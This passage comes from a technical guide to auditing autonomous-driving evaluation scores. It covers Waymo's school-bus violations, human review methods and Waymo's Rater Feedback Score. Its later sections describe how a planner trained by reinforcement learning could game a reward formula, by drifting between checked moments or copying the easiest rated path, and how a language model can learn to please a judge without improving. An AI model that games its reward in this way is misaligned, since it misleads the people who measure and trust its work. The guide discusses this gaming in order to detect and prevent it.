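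The Atlanta incident led the Austin school district (Austin ISD) to check its own recordings. According to the district's assistant police chief, quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, bus drivers had reported nothing, and officers found the violations by reviewing video from stop-arm cameras. In a November 2025 letter to Waymo, the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while the student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

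Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After an August 2025 update changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it and moved out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions. The fix made staying stopped for the bus a higher priority than making way for it.

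The filing does not mention reinforcement learning, so the case is not evidence that a badly designed reward caused the behaviour. It does show that a crash count can look excellent while cars break a law meant to protect children. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which its own car hit something or was hit, because the police data on human drivers work the same way. That rule is sensible for a fair comparison, but it means that passing a bus without touching anyone does not affect the figures.

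Crash data would also take a long time to reveal the danger. Suppose one such pass in 1,000 injures a child. Twenty passes would then have a 98 percent chance of causing no injury. The regulator, NHTSA, investigated without waiting for an injury. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) defines the behaviour under investigation as passing a bus that has its stop arm out or is loading or unloading passengers, whether or not a crash follows.

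Waymo was also measuring the behaviour itself. According to the recall filing, its monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September, and in October its engineers were already analysing a rise in how often its cars passed buses with the stop arm out. So an automatic measure can catch this kind of driving if someone thinks to define one for it.

The recordings don't show that Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers around school buses. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It later drove on, but five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. A fair comparison would need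 the share of encounters in which each kind of driver breaks the rule. The regulator has asked Waymo how many times each car had come across a stopped school bus, which would supply half of that comparison.

In January, the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, although the stop arms were still out, and the car drove on because of that answer.

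The investigation was still going on in late 2026. In November, the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but citations depend on a camera or an officer being there, so they can miss violations too.

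There are other examples besides school buses. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Both behaviors are dangerous, but a crash count would include them only if the car hit something.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

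A designer needs to know why the reviewers disagreed with a reward or score before changing it. The problem may be in the simulator, the scoring rules, the definition of fault, the choice of cases or the review itself.

Simulator artefacts are the easiest to check for. The designer can delete scenarios in which the car starts inside another road user, then rerun the remaining collisions with traffic that can brake. If a collision disappears, the simulator needs fixing, and the reward can probably stay as it is. Penalising the agent for such collisions would teach it to keep clear of vehicles that behave unrealistically.

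Missing context means that the reviewer used a fact that the score doesn't include. EPDMS has no rule about school buses, so a car could drive past a stop arm and still get full marks if it kept its distance from the children. A car that waited might lose points for progress. A check for stop arms can be automated if the recordings have labels for them, but judging whether a driver had a good reason to slow down would be hard to automate, so designers still need people to look at those scenes.

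Human reviews and automatic scores can match on what happened but differ on who should have prevented it, because they define fault differently. When a pedestrian walks into a car that is already swerving, one reviewer may blame the pedestrian and another may blame the car's speed ten seconds earlier. Collecting more drives won't settle this, so the people running the test have to decide what they expect of a careful driver and apply that standard to every system they compare.

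How often a score disagrees with reviewers depends on which cases are selected, even if the score stays the same. Suppose a score agrees with reviewers on 41 percent of hard comparisons and 99 percent of easy ones. Overall agreement is 96 percent if 5 percent of the cases are hard, but 82 percent if 30 percent are. Nobody has measured how common DriveCritic's hard cases are in ordinary driving, so its 41.4 percent can't be converted into an overall error rate for EPDMS.

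Reviewers also make mistakes, which can make a correct score look wrong. The remote assistant in Michigan was doing a task similar to a reviewer's, though not auditing a score, and incorrectly answered a simple question about whether a school bus had its signals on. The car had already stopped correctly and broke the law only after the assistant overruled it.

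## Carrying out a human audit of driving runs

An audit starts with a written question, because the question determines which drives reviewers need to watch. Reviewers can count a score's false alarms by watching only the drives it flagged, but they also need to watch drives it passed to count its misses. To compare two policies, they should watch both drive the same scenes.

The team should finish the scoring rules before the review begins, as Li and colleagues did for PlanContext. Otherwise someone will adjust the score to fit the reviewers' verdicts, and the audit will make the score look better than it is.

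### Sampling the drives that the score passed

Suppose a policy completes 10,000 simulated runs and an automatic score flags 200 of them as dangerous. Reviewers watch all 200 and confirm 120, so 40 percent of the flags were false. If the reviewers stopped there, they would report 120 dangerous runs and treat the 9,800 unflagged runs as safe without having watched any of them.

The team therefore picks 400 of the 9,800 at random, and reviewers find 2 dangerous runs. The estimated total is

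$$120 + \frac{2}{400} \times 9{,}800 = 120 + 49 = 169$$

By this estimate, the score caught 71 percent of the dangerous runs. But the 49 depends on only two runs, so it needs an interval. The Wilson interval works well for small counts. If $\hat p$ is the share of dangerous runs in a sample of $n$, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

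Here the range is 0.14 to 1.80 percent, or about 13 to 177 of the unflagged runs. The total number of dangerous runs is then between 133 and 297, and the score flagged between 40 and 90 percent of them. The audit shows that the score misses some dangerous runs, but not whether it misses a tenth of them or more than half.

A larger sample narrows the interval. The table assumes that reviewers keep finding dangerous runs at the same rate.

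| Unflagged runs reviewed | Dangerous runs found | 95% interval for all 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | 13 to 177 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 21 to 114 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 27 to 90 |
| 4,000 | 20 | 32 to 76 |

About 2,000 runs would be a reasonable choice, since doubling the work again helps much less. (The formula treats the 9,800 as a very large pool. Allowing for its real size would narrow the last two intervals somewhat.)

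The team can also oversample unflagged runs that look suspicious, such as those with hard braking or a pedestrian close by, as long as it weights each group by its true size. This finds more dangerous runs for the same effort, but the number of dangerous runs among the ordinary ones remains uncertain. If reviewers watched 700 of 8,800 ordinary runs and found nothing, the upper end of the interval would still be nearly 50 dangerous runs.

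Reviewer mistakes matter more in the unflagged sample than anywhere else. If reviewers wrongly label one in 200 safe runs dangerous, they will label about two runs dangerous in a sample of 400, even if the score missed no dangerous runs. Other reviewers should therefore check every run labeled dangerous in this sample, without knowing which sample it came from.

### Writing the rubric

A rubric sets out what reviewers should judge and how. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a simple one to label short clips of human driving. Annotators judged whether the driver's behaviour followed "reasonable driving practices under the current scene context", answering yes or no with a brief reason. The written reason is worth the extra time because it shows whether two reviewers who both answered no objected to the same thing.

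*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed rubric that Waymo's raters used to score planned paths in rare and difficult scenes. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or poor efficiency. Raters may deduct more if a path has several faults.

This rubric is clear, but it combines faults of very different severity into one score. Under its deductions, a path whose only fault is a collision scores 8, the same as a path that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible path, so the path with the collision would pass. A safety audit should record danger separately, so that good marks elsewhere cannot offset it.

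For the delivery van, a rubric could ask these questions:

- Did the car touch anyone or anything, or force someone to brake or swerve?
- Would a careful driver who could see only what was visible at that moment have passed at that speed?
- If not, how bad was the likely outcome?
- Is there enough in the recording to tell?

The last question matters because reviewers who have to choose will guess. Two or three people should try the rubric on about 50 drives, discuss where they differed and rewrite the unclear parts. The results should not include these practice drives.

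### Hiding the policy and its score

Reviewers who know that a drive scored 98 will look less carefully for faults, and reviewers who built the policy have a reason to excuse its faults. The team should hide the policy's name and the score, and shuffle the drives so that those from one policy don't all appear together.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests *world models*, which generate video of what might happen next. Most of their training footage ends safely, so the researchers suspected that the models would rarely show a crash. They gave three models the start of 100 real accident recordings, cut off at four different times before impact, and people labelled each generated video as a collision or no collision. The reviewing software hid the model names and randomised the order.

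Half a second before impact, two existing models showed the collision in 9 and 12 percent of the scenes, and the researchers' own model did so in 86 percent. The reviewers didn't know which model made each video, which makes these numbers much more convincing, since the researchers wanted their model to do well. The paper gives a Wilson interval of about 78 to 91 percent for 86 of 100, so chance can't explain the gap. The researchers' model also showed a false collision in four of 50 ordinary clips from the same collection, or 8 percent, but with so few clips the interval is wide, from 3 to 19 percent.

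The description of the review doesn't say how many people labelled the videos or how often they agreed. Reviewers may also have been able to identify the models even though the names were hidden. Vehicles sometimes vanished in the videos, and a reviewer might learn to associate such glitches with a particular model. Driving policies can also be recognisable, for example if they stop far back from junctions. A team can test the masking by asking reviewers to guess which policy drove and checking whether they do better than chance.

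### Two reviewers and a rule for disputes

At least two people should judge each drive separately. With a single reviewer, as in DriveCritic, nobody can tell a careful judgement from a personal preference. The reviewers should also come from outside the team that built the policy, unlike the reviewers who excused most of Gigaflow's collisions.

The team needs to decide beforehand how to settle disagreements between reviewers. A simple rule is that a third person judges the drive without seeing the other two answers, and the majority decides. Alternatively, the reviewers can discuss each case until they all agree, but then the team must save the original answers, because only those show how much the reviewers differed. For safety, it is also sensible to report how many drives at least one reviewer called dangerous.

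Drives that remain unclear should stay in the results, labeled as unclear. Discarding them can change what an audit measures, as Sun and colleagues appear to have shown unintentionally. They tested DriveJudge on the path comparisons from DriveCritic but first removed those with no clear preference, which cut the test from 1,166 pairs to 862.

The number of missing pairs, 304, equals the number of progress-only pairs in which DriveCritic's reviewer preferred the slower human path. Always picking the human path is right in 70.5 percent of the remaining pairs (608 of 862). The reviewer chose the human path in 608 lane-and-progress pairs, so this figure is also consistent with the filter having removed those 304 progress-only pairs. If so, the faster path is the right answer in every remaining progress-only pair. EPDMS agreed with the reviewer in 41.4 percent of the original pairs and 56.5 percent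 of the filtered ones, and the filter alone would account for nearly all of that rise.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two reviewers each watch the same 100 drives and give these answers:

| | Second reviewer: dangerous | Second reviewer: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: dangerous | 6 | 4 |
| First reviewer: acceptable | 4 | 86 |

They agree on 92 drives, which sounds excellent. But someone who called every drive acceptable without watching would agree with either of them on 90. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

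$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both reviewers answered at random at their usual rates. Each called 10 percent of the drives dangerous, so $p_e$ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each reviewer had called half of the drives dangerous, the same 92 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

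Kappa is low because the reviewers agreed on only six of the 14 drives that at least one of them called dangerous, as the table shows. The estimate is also imprecise because the sample is only 100 drives, and a rough 95 percent interval runs from 0.26 to 0.85.

Kappa doesn't show which way raters disagree. *Reading Scene States* (2026), a study of harmful answers from vision-language models, compared an automatic judge's verdicts on 50 answers with the majority vote of three people who had not seen them. Agreement was 92 percent and kappa was 0.78. But the people counted 80 percent of the attacks as successful and the judge only 72 percent, so all four disagreements were attacks that the judge had missed. An audit should therefore publish the full table of agreements and disagreements as well as kappa. For three or more reviewers, Fleiss' kappa measures agreement across the whole group. It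 was 0.75 for the three people in this study.

### What reviewers get wrong

Hindsight bias is the hardest error for raters to avoid. The same fast pass looks confident if it ended without a collision and reckless if a pedestrian stepped out. In Xu and colleagues' procedure, raters look for the earliest moment when the danger is visible, which is good practice. But their software also lets raters move through the recording and compare each planned path with what other road users did next. This helps them spot collisions but could also make a risky path look safe because nobody was behind the van. A better approach is to stop the video at the moment of decision, have raters record an answer, then play the rest and ask them again.

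Reviewers also depend on what the cameras show. The videos in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* came from one forward-facing camera, so a collision at the side could be out of view. Waymo's raters had eight cameras, a map and labelled road users, although wrong labels could mislead them just as they can distort a score. Some qualities can't be judged reliably by eye, which is partly why Song and colleagues left one of the comfort measures out of their analysis.

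Fatigue is worse when danger is rare. A reviewer who watches 400 unflagged runs may see two dangerous ones, hours apart, and can easily stop paying attention after a hundred ordinary drives. The team can mix in drives it knows are dangerous and count how many each reviewer catches. If reviewers catch only 80 percent of them, the estimate of 49 should rise to about 61. The planted drives must not count towards the results and should not be much more obvious than real ones. Short sessions also help. So does repeating a few drives, because a reviewer who gives different answers to the same drive is probably tired or unsure of the rubric.

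Even a perfect reviewer can't learn much about events too rare to appear in the sample. If reviewers watch $n$ drives and find no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous drives could still be as high as about $3/n$. Showing that fewer than one drive in 10,000 is dangerous would therefore take about 30,000 drives with no dangerous ones. Teams usually have to build difficult scenes to study such events, but these scenes can't show how often the events happen on the road.

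Driving norms differ between places, so the rubric should state which country's traffic law applies. If reviewers from two places consistently disagree, the team should report both results rather than an average, which may not reflect anyone's view.

### Vision-language models as assistants

Watching 2,000 drives takes people a long time, so an auditor may want to use a vision-language model instead. In *DriveJudge*, Sun and colleagues tested this approach on 1,083 two-second clips of human driving, of which annotators had judged 23.3 percent unreasonable. The table gives each method's AUC, the percent chance that it scores a random reasonable clip above a random unreasonable one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50.

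| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, asked directly | 48.6 |
| Gemini 3.1, asked directly | 56.6 |
| EPDMS | 57.7 |
| DriveJudge (8 billion parameters) | 78.9 |

GPT-5.4 also classified 76.7 percent of the clips correctly when a score above 0.7 counted as reasonable, but calling every clip reasonable would give the same accuracy. Both general-purpose models now have successors that may do better.

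DriveJudge did well because it was trained on human labels and used EPDMS for the measurements. Its model uses the scene to select which EPDMS rules apply, for example ignoring lane keeping when the car moves over for roadworks. Ordinary code then calculates the score. A smaller version reached 78.0 with this method, but only 68.7 when it had the same kind of training and produced the score directly.

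However, DriveJudge can only drop rules from EPDMS, not add any. A drive with full marks on every rule keeps its full score whichever rules DriveJudge drops. DriveJudge can therefore excuse false alarms, but it can't catch behavior that EPDMS has no rule about, such as passing a school bus. The test couldn't reveal this weakness because all the clips came from driving that had scored badly on some rule.

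These models may also not always use the video. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested six open-source models on driving questions and found that they gave confident decisions even without an image. They also reacted little to changes in the weather and favoured particular answers depending on how the question was worded. A team can test its own assistant the same way by removing the video, and if the verdicts hardly change, the assistant is useless as a reviewer.

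Models are more reliable when comparing texts. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model checked whether written answers about driving scenes matched the correct ones, and its verdicts on 100 sampled answers agreed almost perfectly with people's (kappa 0.96). But the model was given the correct answers, which an auditor doesn't have.

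A vision-language model is probably most useful for sorting the unflagged drives, so that people watch more of the suspicious ones. People should still watch a random sample of the drives the model considers safe. They should also give their own answers before seeing the model's, or their agreement will be little evidence that the model is right.

### Waymo's Rater Feedback Score

A team that has paid for human ratings will want to train on them. Waymo's *Rater Feedback Score* (RFS) makes this easy by turning a fixed set of ratings into a score for any new path. In each scene, raters choose three paths from a small set of computer-generated candidates and rate them from 0 to 10. At least one must be a good path, and the others show different or worse behaviour.

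The program compares a planner's path with each rated path at two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. Let $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ be the distances between them lengthwise and sideways, and $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ the tolerances. Then

$$m = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}}, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right), \qquad \text{score} = s_{\text{rater}} \times 0.1^{\max(m - 1,\, 0)}$$

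At speeds of 11 m/s or more, the tolerances are 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways at 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. They shrink by half for a slow car. The planner gets the full rating within the tolerances, and the score falls quickly outside them. The program takes the best match among the three paths at each moment, averages the two moments, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

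For example, a fast car that follows a path rated 10 but is 6 metres too far ahead at 3 seconds scores 3.2 for that moment. If it is back within tolerance at 5 seconds, it scores 10 there, and the average of the two scores is 6.6.

Unlike plain distance from the recorded path, RFS allows for several good ways to drive. But nobody looks at the planner's own path. A path nearly a metre to the left of one rated 10 also scores 10, even if that shift makes the car hit a cyclist. The minimum score of 4 also hides differences, because a path the raters considered terrible gets the same score as a harmless one they never saw.

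### When audit results become the reward

Xu and colleagues report that Poutine, the best entry in their comparison, used RFS as its reward for GRPO and scored 7.99. AutoVLA, which used distance from the recorded path, scored 7.56. They conclude that reinforcement learning works well when the reward matches the test. Waymo kept the test ratings private, so Poutine couldn't have memorised them, but it was trained on the same formula used to score it.

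*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways a planner could exploit that formula. RFS checks only two moments, so the path can drift anywhere between them as long as it returns in time. RFS also takes the best match, so the planner can learn whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy.

Scoring the path at every second from 1 to 5 is meant to prevent drifting. Replacing the maximum with a weighted sum over all the rated paths is meant to stop the planner from picking an easy match. Each path's weight is proportional to $e^{\tau y_p}$, where $y_p$ is its rating, and the planner can't influence the weights. A higher $\tau$ makes the best path count for more. With ratings of 9, 6 and 3 and $\tau$ at 0.3, a planner that matches only the path rated 9 scores 5.7, and one that matches only the path rated 6 scores 1.6.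 Under the maximum, they would score 9 and 6.

Lu and colleagues trained on 338 of Waymo's rated scenes and tested on the other 100, using the standard RFS. These are the best test scores during each run:

| Reward used in training | Test RFS |
|---|---|
| Standard RFS | 7.99 |
| All five seconds, maximum | 7.97 |
| Two moments, weighted sum | 8.15 |
| All five seconds, weighted sum | 8.13 |
| The same with a lower $\tau$ (their final choice) | 8.21 |

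The weighted sum seems to have helped a little. Checking every second made no visible difference, but the test could hardly have shown one, because standard RFS ignores the seconds in between. If a planner learned to swerve at 2 seconds and return by 3, both the reward and the test would miss the swerve, and only people watching the new paths could catch it.

The 100 held-out test scenes did reveal another problem. In one version of the training, all the attempts at a scene followed the same predicted intention, such as turning left. The score on the training scenes kept rising, reaching 8.16, while the score on the test scenes fell from a peak of 7.86. Even in the final version, RFS rose by 1.26 across all 438 scenes, most of which were training scenes, but by only 0.52 on the test scenes.

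However, Lu and colleagues also used those 100 scenes to choose when to stop training, so the best test scores are probably a little too high. A team that does this needs a third set of scenes for the final audit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of training on human preferences, explains why accurate predictions on unused labels aren't enough. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including behaviour that was rare or absent when people gave their ratings, so people need to review new drives as well.

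*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains language models on written criteria. Every 20 training steps, the researchers grade the same answers with the judge used for training and with a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between the two judges' scores is a sign that the model is learning to score well with the first judge without giving better answers. For a driving policy, human reviewers could judge a few dozen fresh drives at each checkpoint, and the team could plot their verdicts against the reward.

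Nobody should use the final audit set's scenes, ratings or reviewers' comments to train the policy, adjust the reward or pick a checkpoint. If the audit finds that the car passes stopped school buses, the team should fix the reward, but those drives then count as training data and the next audit needs new drives.
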